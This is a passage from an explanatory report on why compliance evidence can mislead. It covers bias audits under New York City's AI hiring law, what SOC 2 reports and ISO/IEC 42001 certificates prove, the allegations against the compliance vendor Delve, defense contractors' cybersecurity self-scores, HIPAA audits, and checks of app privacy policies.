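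Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether missing evidence of compliance means that the employer broke the rule or that the rule did not apply. They list seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice, and the city's rules indicate which would be breaches.

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
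| It sent the notice by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It posted the document where few people would find it | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
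| It had an audit and chose not to publish the result | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |

Of the 26 employers that replied to inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and they may have been right. Another employer published an audit report but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Some told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers tools whose score counts for more than any other criterion.

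The students searched only four months after enforcement began, when there were few auditors to hire. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, and the study did not compare small employers with large ones, so it offers little evidence about small firms.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, some of them vendors, and estimated that about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the audit or stopped using the tool. Some organizations had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old one could compare them.

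A few omissions were visible in the reports themselves. For example, employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits.

### Why were nearly all the published ratios above 0.8?

Some of the 18 employers posted the same report as their vendor, so there were 13 different reports, with 386 impact ratios. Only nine were below 0.8. If these reports were typical, hiring software in New York would rarely fail the four-fifths rule.

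The larger collection looks worse. Gerchick and colleagues counted 116 audits in their 44 reports, because one report can cover several tools or jobs, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. For example, if ten audits have 20 ratios each and five of the audits have one low ratio, only 2.5% of the ratios are low, but half the audits contain one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved ethnicity, either alone or in combination with sex.

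Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day is $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the person suing. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have taken the report down because it stopped using the tool in New York.

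Auditors have seen more of these unpublished results. Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Wright and colleagues, drawing on those interviews, report that auditors said many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors have a financial interest in saying that tools need audits. Still, their accounts are the best available evidence that employers publish selectively, which would explain why so few of the published ratios are low.

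Even a report that an employer publishes in good faith can mislead, because many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all (36 of 150 women selected) and 1.43 if it selected them all (86 of 150).

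Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The published ratios could be roughly right, but the reports do not contain enough information to confirm it.

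Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since a ratio based on a handful of people means little. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors left out 20% of the ratios under this rule, most of them for Indigenous groups.

### Vendors control the data

The employer has to produce the audit, but the vendor often has the data needed for it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that vendors were among the biggest obstacles and that the audit team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors prevented access. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors can also decline to take part by citing trade secrets. An employer that wants to comply could therefore be unable to get a proper audit. It could stop using the tool, but that may be expensive if its whole recruitment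 process depends on it.

Whoever supplies the data can influence the result. The same auditor said it would be easy to "pick rows that would give stellar results", but claimed never to do so. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) observed that the law does not say how old the data may be or where they must come from. The ethnic breakdown in some published audits made them suspect that the applicants were not from New York. They suggest that regulators fully re-examine a random sample of audited systems. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits.

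Some employers had no data on their applicants' sex or ethnicity to supply. The city forbids auditors to guess these details, but people told Groves and colleagues that guessing still happened, often from applicants' names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

The law allows audits to use test data when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. They found audits whose scores came from a random-number function, so those scores cannot show how a tool treats people.

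Pooled data can hide a disparity at a single employer. An employer may publish an audit based on data from several customers of the same vendor if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose ten employers use the same tool and pool their data. At one, the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. At the other nine combined, it selects 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women. Across all ten, it selects 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. All ten employers can publish that figure, including the one where men were twice as likely to be selected.

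Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like shared results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI Consulting Group did each audit. Pooling data from several employers is legal and may explain the matching figures, so they are not evidence of wrongdoing. It also lets a small vendor pay for one audit that serves all its customers. But readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose report they were reading.

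Better access to the tool would solve part of this problem. The city's rules don't specify how auditors get access. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to enter their own test cases and observe the results. An auditor could then test the software without relying on the vendor's records, but would still need information from each employer about how it uses the scores.

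### How the city enforced the law

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

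The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote for the blog of DCI, an audit firm that would gain business from stricter enforcement. The violations are unconfirmed, and one company may account for several. But the city's staff could have read the same published reports, so they probably missed a good deal.

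DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" but did not use it for these reviews. The department also did not consult the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise. It left its own inspection procedure unused for two years, which is close to policy-practice decoupling.

Neither review covered employers that had published nothing. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. An employer that hid a bad result, or never had an audit, would not have been on either list.

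The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

Complaints would have been a poor source of information even if the hotline had worked. The department's guide asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, but applicants learn that an employer uses a tool mainly from the employer's notice. Applicants who get no notice have no reason to complain and probably could not name the tool if they did.

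The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Breaches may be uncommon, but the city would probably have missed any widespread non-compliance because it had reviewed only employers that published audits, and most test complaints had been misrouted.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether companies renew their audits. It would not study why it received so few complaints or set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some of them.

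Accounts also differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations but that the department rarely carried them out.

### A new commissioner in 2026

Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the FTC, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The alert lists pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported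 in October that Levine's strategy for regulating AI emphasized enforcing existing laws.

More staff and a firmer strategy make inspections more likely, but they are not evidence that more employers now publish audits. Law firms also have a commercial reason to warn clients about enforcement. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, which may bring a more specific change. An inspector who watches a recruiter work can see whether the software's score outweighs everything else, and so whether the law applies. The department could then find violations that researchers cannot detect from employers' websites.

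### Which design choices hid the gap?

Letting employers decide whether the law covered them did the most damage, because no one could then tell whether a missing report broke the law. While the city was drafting its rules, civil society groups warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves, but industry groups wanted to keep them. Groves and colleagues found evidence that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would then have to pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions, but a missing report from an employer known to use a covered system would be a breach.

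The city also kept no public register of audits. A register would have saved researchers hundreds of hours and prevented employers from replacing old reports unnoticed. But a register alone would not have shown why most employers had published nothing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they start using a tool. An inspector who found an unregistered tool in use would then have a clear case, unless the employer could simply declare the tool exempt.

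Relying on complaints made the other two weaknesses worse, because applicants knew even less than the researchers about which tools employers used and how much weight those tools carried.

The law changed what some employers do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York to comply. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits had prompted clients to think about responsible AI. Nobody knows how common such changes are, because an employer with no audit on its website may have stopped using the tool or hidden its audit.

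The city could have let employers decide whether the law applied to them and still been able to tell exempt employers from noncompliant ones. For example, it could have required each employer to file a short statement naming its hiring software and, if it claimed an exemption, explaining how much the software's score counted in its decisions. Inspectors could then have visited a few of those employers and compared their statements with what their recruiters did.

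## How much does a vendor's certificate or audit report prove?

New York's law applies only to hiring tools, and it makes employers responsible for the audit. A buyer who wants proof that a small AI vendor controls its systems usually has to ask the vendor, which may send a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Both are better evidence than the vendor's own policy because an outsider has checked something, but how much better depends on what the outsider checked and how carefully.

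### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an attestation: an independent examiner signs an opinion on whether a firm's claims about its controls are fair. In the United States, the examiner must be a licensed accountant (CPA) who follows the standards of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stressed in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is "not a certification", because firms with a report have not all passed the same test. A report can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

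The vendor describes its system and lists its controls, and the auditor assesses them. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether staff operated them over a period, often three to twelve months. If a hiring-software firm added a bias review to its release checklist on Monday, a Type I report could cover the new control by Friday, but a Type II report would require records of actual reviews.

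Auditors usually check a sample of those records. Suppose the firm lists the bias review as a control, ships 40 versions and reviews 36 of them. If the auditor picks five versions at random, the chance that all five had a review is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36, or about 57%. If the firm reviewed only 20 of the 40, the chance falls to about 2%, and if it reviewed none, every version sampled would lack a review. A small sample can miss occasional lapses but should reveal that a control is never carried out.

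This works only if the auditor has a complete list of releases and asks for the records. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that in a rushed examination the auditor may take the client's word instead. Auditors also can't test a control if the occasion for it never arises. For example, if no customer leaves during the period, they can't check whether the firm deletes departing customers' data, the kind of promise Everalbum broke.

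For a buyer of AI, the biggest limitation is that the vendor chooses the controls. The invented firm could list its passwords, backups and staff training, leave out the bias review, and still receive an accurate report with no exceptions. Even an audit of processing integrity would not rule out bias, because software can process every application exactly as designed and still rank women lower than equally qualified men.

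### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO publishes the standard but leaves certification to separate companies called certification bodies. National accreditation bodies oversee many of these companies. The auditor normally reads the firm's documents first, then interviews staff and looks at a sample of records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

The certificate covers how a firm manages AI. The standard requires a firm to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide what to do about them and check its own progress, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. An auditor could accept the invented firm's comparison of average scores, even though that comparison doesn't show the difference in who gets an interview. A certificate can therefore be good evidence against policy-practice decoupling but weak evidence against means-ends decoupling.

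| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who issues it** | A licensed accounting firm | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
| **What the auditor checks** | Design of the listed controls on one date | Design of the listed controls, and records of their use over a period | Documents, interviews and a sample of records |
| **What a customer sees** | The system description, the controls and the auditor's opinion | The same, plus each test and its result | Usually a short certificate that states its scope |
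| **What it leaves out** | Whether staff keep using the controls, and whether the AI behaves well | Controls the vendor did not list, and usually whether the AI behaves well | Anything outside the stated scope, and whether the AI behaves well |

The audit firm Schellman calls ISO/IEC 42001 "risk management-focused", and Sensiba, another audit firm, associates it with "high-level AI governance". Both contrast it with AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents that includes technical tests of the product. The firms have a commercial reason to present the two standards as complementary, because they can then sell both audits to the same customer. But the distinction is real, and Zeltser agrees in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that existing certifications do not cover risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in the text it reads.

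The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-funded start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification with the company. The partners called it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is still in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. A buyer of hiring software would still need to ask whether the tests compared how the product ranks different groups of applicants.

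For now, a clean SOC 2 report from an AI vendor may contain nothing specific to AI. The AICPA has proposed new criteria for the examinations, which the accounting firm KPMG expects to cover AI. It is taking comments on them until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) describes a second proposal, which would change the rules for how vendors describe their systems.

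The quality of ISO/IEC 42001 audits is harder to judge. The standard was published only in December 2023, so researchers have had little time to compare certified firms with others, as they have for older management standards. At the certified start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, the auditor may have checked mainly what the governance officer did, but one small firm is very weak evidence about certificates in general.

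### The allegations against Delve

Preparing for a SOC 2 audit can take a small firm hundreds of hours, and dozens of companies now sell software to shorten the work. Some of this software is useful, such as tools that collect evidence directly from a firm's systems so that staff don't have to submit dozens of screenshots. But most of these companies are not accounting firms and cannot sign the report, so some refer customers to accountants who will.

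Delve was one of these companies. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to the university's student newspaper, The Tech, in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its customers included AI start-ups such as Lovable. Delve's product listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also offered help with ISO/IEC 42001.

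In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that their confidential audit reports were fraudulent and had been publicly accessible through a spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive replied that human error had exposed a document with links to "draft audit reports", and that the claims about the audits were false. In March 2026, the pseudonymous DeepDelver published a much longer accusation in *Delve* (2026). DeepDelver worked for a company that had used Delve, and had compared notes with people at other customers.

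DeepDelver alleged that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and a risk assessment that listed the same ten risks for every customer. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, which audit firms then signed without real checks. If this is true, the audits were not meaningfully independent.

DeepDelver admits that their company adopted Delve's standard policies although staff knew they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. When potential customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's software answered from those policies, so the answers reported tests that the company had never done. The company did not correct them. Some buyers never opened the SOC 2 report, but others asked for the test results behind it, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't produce them. This policy-practice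 decoupling began with a lack of capacity and became deception when staff knowingly let false answers stand. DeepDelver has an obvious reason to put most of the blame on Delve.

Delve denied the allegations. It said that independent auditors issue the reports, that it only provides templates, and that the reports are similar because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. By then Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. Lovable and two other customers announced they were moving to rival services.

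Neither decision proves the allegations, since a company may drop a supplier simply because its own customers have become suspicious. The AICPA said it was looking into anonymous allegations against a compliance vendor, presumably Delve, and would take action against any members who had broken its standards. It is unclear whether a court or regulator has since established what happened. IANS warned in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that the legal risk from flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them.

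### What comparing the reports revealed

DeepDelver published the leaked files along with counts that other people can check. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software that scans devices automatically, and 492 contained the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies. These figures do not mean that the reports were identical, and they are fairly weak evidence of wrongdoing because, as Delve pointed out, companies that use the same template will describe similar controls in the same words.

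Shared test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, all 259 that were Type II had the same conclusions for four controls that the auditor "could not" test. The stated reason was always that no relevant event had occurred. According to the reports, no company had a security incident, made a significant change to key roles or lost a customer during the period, which was three months according to DeepDelver. One of the conclusions was missing the same word in every report.

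Someone reading just one of these reports would have had little reason to doubt that a small start-up kept all its customers for three months. But if each company independently had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all 259 did would be less than one in 500,000. Even with a 99% chance for each company, it would be only about 7%. The pattern strongly suggests that somebody copied the conclusions into the reports.

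A careful reader could have found some errors in a single report. All 259 reports listed cybersecurity insurance as a control but gave a test result about security incidents, which does not show whether the company had insurance. One customer claimed in its own detailed system description that the audit covered all five SOC 2 subjects, although the tests covered only security. Either error could be ordinary carelessness if it appeared once, but the insurance error appeared in all 259 reports, which suggests that nobody was checking the results.

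Delve's best defense is that these were drafts, and an auditor might replace placeholder conclusions after doing the tests. As evidence against this, DeepDelver reported that some drafts contained the auditor's final opinion before the customer had filled in a description of its own company. DeepDelver also compared drafts with the final versions that customers had published and found that the text was the same except for an added digital signature.

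That is considerable evidence that the conclusions came first. It does not show that any particular customer had poor security, since a firm can run its controls well and still get a worthless report. The claims about invented board minutes and employee records rest more on former customers' accounts and screenshots than on the comparison.

Accountants had noticed the pattern before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026 Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some providers would be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with those providers, but the AICPA has since taken the problem seriously enough to change its own checks.

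Accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which another accountant examines a selection of their work. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. For instance, if a firm finishes its audits implausibly fast, the reviewer may select about five audits from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier years. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are signs that the auditor did not design the work for each client. If so, the audits do not meet professional standards.

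Peer review can miss the worst offenders because someone who signs reports without a license is unlikely to have enrolled. The AICPA tells accountants to be wary of contracts with software providers that restrict what the accountants may examine or when, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements*. Pawlicki maintains that most firms hire credible auditors. That may well be true, but she gave no figures and represents the profession.

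Most customers cannot make the same comparison, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a small business may receive only one or two a year. A bank with 200 software vendors already has enough reports to do it, if its staff read them.

### What a clean report tells a buyer

A buyer can work out how much a clean report should change their mind by imagining 200 vendors. Suppose 100 are decoupled and the other 100 are sound and always pass the audit. Before seeing a report, the buyer should put the chance that a given vendor is decoupled at 50%.

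Suppose an audit covers 100 decoupled vendors and 100 sound ones, and all the sound ones pass. If the audit catches 30% of the decoupled vendors, the other 70 pass too, so 170 vendors have a clean report. The chance that a vendor with a clean report is decoupled is 70/170, or 41%. If the audit catches 90%, only 10 decoupled vendors pass, and the chance is 10/110, or 9%.

In general, if *d* is the share of vendors that are decoupled and *c* is the share of those that the audit catches, the chance that a vendor with a clean report is decoupled is *d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)]. The table also gives results for a market where only a fifth of vendors are decoupled.

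| Share of decoupled vendors the audit catches | Chance of decoupling after a clean report, if half of vendors are decoupled | The same chance, if a fifth are decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 41% | 15% |
| 90% | 9% | 2% |

With a weak audit, the buyer's estimate depends mostly on what they believed beforehand. All these inputs are assumptions, and the catch rate is especially hard to know because a decoupled vendor that passes looks the same as a sound one. Auditors also sometimes fault sound vendors. If 10% of the sound vendors failed, the 41% would rise to 70/160, or 44%.

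A second clean report a year later helps only if the new audit could catch what the first one missed. If it has an independent 30% chance of catching each remaining decoupled vendor, 49 of the original 100 pass both audits, and the chance that a vendor with two clean reports is decoupled falls to 49/149, or 33%. If the auditor repeats the same inadequate tests, the same 70 pass again and the chance stays at 41%.

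The 0% row applies both to an auditor who signs without testing anything, as DeepDelver alleged, and to an honest audit that did not cover the control the buyer cares about. If the invented firm's SOC 2 report covers only data security, a competent auditor could test every listed control without learning that nobody reviews the software for bias. Buyers who care about bias reviews should therefore check that the list of controls includes them before reading the auditor's opinion.

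## Which checks have exposed paper compliance in other fields?

To measure how many decoupled AI vendors an audit catches, someone would have to independently re-examine vendors that had already passed. In other fields, people have done this kind of check by comparing firms' claims with government assessments, with how apps and cars behave in use, with how staff answer undercover requests, and with what employees know.

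### Defense suppliers that scored themselves

The US Defense Department (DoD) relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information must meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. Each supplier scores itself and enters the result in a government database. It starts at 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, down to a minimum of −203.

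Government assessors check some of these scores. The rule that set up the system, published in the Federal Register (2020), calls a self-assessment "Basic" and the two types of government assessment "Medium" and "High". In a Medium assessment, officials read and discuss the supplier's security plan, which should explain how the supplier meets each requirement. In a High assessment, they also verify the controls, on site or remotely.

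In September 2022 Nick DelRosso, an official at the DoD's assessment center, presented results for 16 suppliers that had both a self-score and a Medium assessment. According to Etactics' summary of the talk, the suppliers gave themselves an average score of about 56, and the assessors gave them an average of about −58. The assessors had therefore deducted an average of about 168 points from the maximum score of 110. They can deduct at most five points per requirement, so they found an average of at least 33 of the 110 requirements unmet.

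Many suppliers changed their scores after the center announced in March 2022 that Medium assessments would begin, but before anyone had assessed them. Over the next four months, 156 suppliers cut their scores by more than 100 points, according to a report on the same talk in *CMMC Update*, a consultant's newsletter (Snodgrass, 2022). One went from a perfect 110 to −203. A company's security rarely gets that much worse in four months, so most of these suppliers' old scores were probably far too high. Some other suppliers raised their scores considerably, so not all the errors were in the companies' favor.

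DelRosso suggested that suppliers had misunderstood the requirements, and Snodgrass agreed. Misunderstanding may well explain the incorrect scores, but not why so many suppliers noticed them only when an inspection became likely. The announcement cost the government very little and exposed about ten times as many incorrect scores as there were suppliers in the comparison. It would presumably stop working if suppliers no longer believed they might be inspected.

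The 114-point difference between self-scores and assessors' scores is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only sixteen suppliers. If the center picked them because their scores seemed suspicious, the gap for the average supplier would be smaller. A Medium assessment also depends on the supplier's security plan. Amira Armond, who runs an assessment company, told an audience that poor plans were the most common problem she saw in small businesses. Many just restate the requirement, with sentences such as "We have strong passwords". Armond's plan for her own five-person company is more than 100 pages long. A small supplier with excellent passwords and a two-page plan would score badly, so some of the 114 points may reflect missing descriptions instead of missing controls. A supplier with a well-written plan that nobody follows could appear more secure than it is.

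Other government checks also found many unmet requirements. README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* cites the center's director, who said that three-quarters of the 220 suppliers it assessed over about three years had not implemented baseline controls and had to agree to fix them. That figure doesn't distinguish a supplier that missed a few requirements from one that missed eighty. For a 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, tested security controls at nine of them, and found that contractors did not consistently protect the information. In a later audit of research contractors, the Inspector General found five that did not use automated controls to restrict removable storage and four that left unused accounts open. DoD contracting officers had not verified whether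 the contractors complied. Neither audit used a random sample, so the results can't show how common these failures are.

*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) gives the center's list of the ten requirements that suppliers most often failed to meet. Approved encryption is first and multifactor login second, but at least half of the list consists of tasks that staff must keep repeating, such as scanning for weaknesses, reviewing logs and testing the plan for responding to an attack. This suggests that suppliers often fall short on recurring work. Unlike encryption, which a firm can buy once, a log review takes staff time every week, much as a bias review would take staff time at the invented hiring-software firm before every release.

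### Why the Pentagon paused outside assessments

The DoD responded to unreliable self-scores with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require many suppliers to have an outside company assess them every three years. The requirement was due to start on 10 November 2026. In July the department suspended it but kept self-assessments, according to *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026).

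The reason was cost. The DoD cited Small Business Administration estimates that certification would cost a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment (MeriTalk, 2026). If the two groups of businesses are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the expense would remain without the outside assessor, and most of the money would go on meeting and documenting the requirements. GAO reports that the DoD's own estimates for the assessments alone range from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type.

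SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to the DoD's request for comments supported the pause. They were mostly companies that the program would have assessed. The government still does some assessments itself. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 audit found the DoD had not properly vetted the companies it authorized as outside assessors.

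In a 2026 survey of 302 contractors, the average self-score was 51, up from 33 in 2025 and −12 in 2024. But only 65% of those that had submitted a score were very or extremely confident that it was accurate, down from 89% in 2025. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, paid for the survey, and a third of the contractors had not submitted a score. Contractors may have learned enough about the requirements to doubt their own answers, but the rise in scores is still poor evidence that their security improved.

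### Medical providers and their contractors

HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patients' data for them, such as billing companies. In 2016 and 2017, the US health department's Office for Civil Rights audited 166 healthcare organizations and 41 contractors, and it published the results in its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). Of the healthcare organizations, 83 were medical practitioners and 27 were pharmacies, so many were probably small.

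The office chose both groups at random, so these audits are better evidence of how common failures are than the defense comparisons or the FTC's cases. It drew the healthcare organizations from several categories to get a mix of sizes and types, and the contractors from lists those organizations supplied. It then randomly assigned 103 of the healthcare organizations to an audit of privacy and breach notices and the other 63 to an audit of security.

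Each organization had ten business days to send its documents. The office asked for policies and for evidence that staff had used them, such as earlier risk analyses or records of patients asking for their files. Auditors rated each requirement from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). They could give a 4 for a policy copied directly from a trade association's template.

| Requirement | Healthcare organizations rated 1 or 2 | Contractors rated 1 or 2 |
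|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice prominently online | 75 of 103 (73%) | Not audited |
| Tell patients about a data breach on time | 73 of 103 (71%) | Not audited |
| Put the required content in the privacy notice | 36 of 103 (35%) | Not audited |
| Give patients access to their records | 11 of 103 (11%) | Not audited |
| Analyze security risks | 9 of 63 (14%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| Reduce those risks adequately | 4 of 63 (6%) | 5 of 41 (12%) |

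The organizations did best on what outsiders could easily see. Anyone can check a clinic's website for a privacy notice, but patients cannot tell whether the clinic has analyzed its security risks. The office assigned organizations to the two audits at random, so the security group is unlikely to have contained worse organizations by chance. But posting a notice is also much easier than managing risks, so the pattern does not prove that visibility made the difference. The contractors' slightly better results on security could be due to chance, since only a handful in either group did well.

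Some of these failures were clearly policy-practice decoupling. Organizations submitted policy manuals from other companies, with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Others had planned to encrypt their data but never did. Many relied on outside companies to analyze their risks, and those companies often failed to meet the requirements too. Organizations also wrongly assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule.

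But the ratings do not show how many organizations had policies that did not match their practice. A clinic could get a 5 because it had no policy, ignored its policy, or did the work but kept no record. Some may have sent the wrong documents. Of the 56 organizations that replied to the auditors' draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request for documents. One organization's submission included a description of a patient's prescription coverage, which is unrelated to security risks.

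Asking for older records helped the auditors recognize a lag. One small provider had an inadequate risk analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a thorough one from 2015, so it was catching up. A current policy alone would not have shown that. But the auditors never visited, so they had to trust that the records described what staff had done. They could also tell only whether an organization had taken the steps that should protect patients' data, not whether the data was safe.

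### What apps do with users' data

Anyone can download a mobile app and read its privacy policy, so researchers can compare the two without the developer's help. Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Automated Analysis of Privacy Requirements for Mobile Apps* (2017), working with the office of California's attorney general. Their software searched each policy for statements about practices such as collecting a user's location, then searched the app's code for commands that would carry out those practices. It flagged an app if the code could collect location data and the policy did not disclose it.

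One study checked 17,991 free Android apps, of which 9,050 had a privacy policy. As many as 41% of the apps with a policy could have been collecting location data without disclosing it, and 17% could have been sharing it with other companies. In a larger study in 2019, Zimmeck and colleagues analyzed more than a million apps and found at least one possible problem with location data in 12.1% of them. The two samples differed greatly, so the lower figure does not show that apps had improved.

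These are only possible violations, because the software can misread a policy or find a command that the app never runs. Even a fairly accurate tool produces many false alarms when most apps follow their policies. If 100 of 1,000 apps break their policies, and the tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest, 90 of the 180 flagged apps will be false alarms. A regulator would need to check each flagged app by hand before accusing anyone.

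Researchers can avoid the problem of unused code by running the app and recording what it sends. Andow, Mahmud and colleagues compared such recordings with the policies of 13,796 apps in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2020). Up to 42.4% of the apps sent data that their policies described incorrectly or left out. The comparison considered who received the data, because a policy might disclose that the developer collects a user's location without mentioning that an advertising company also receives it.

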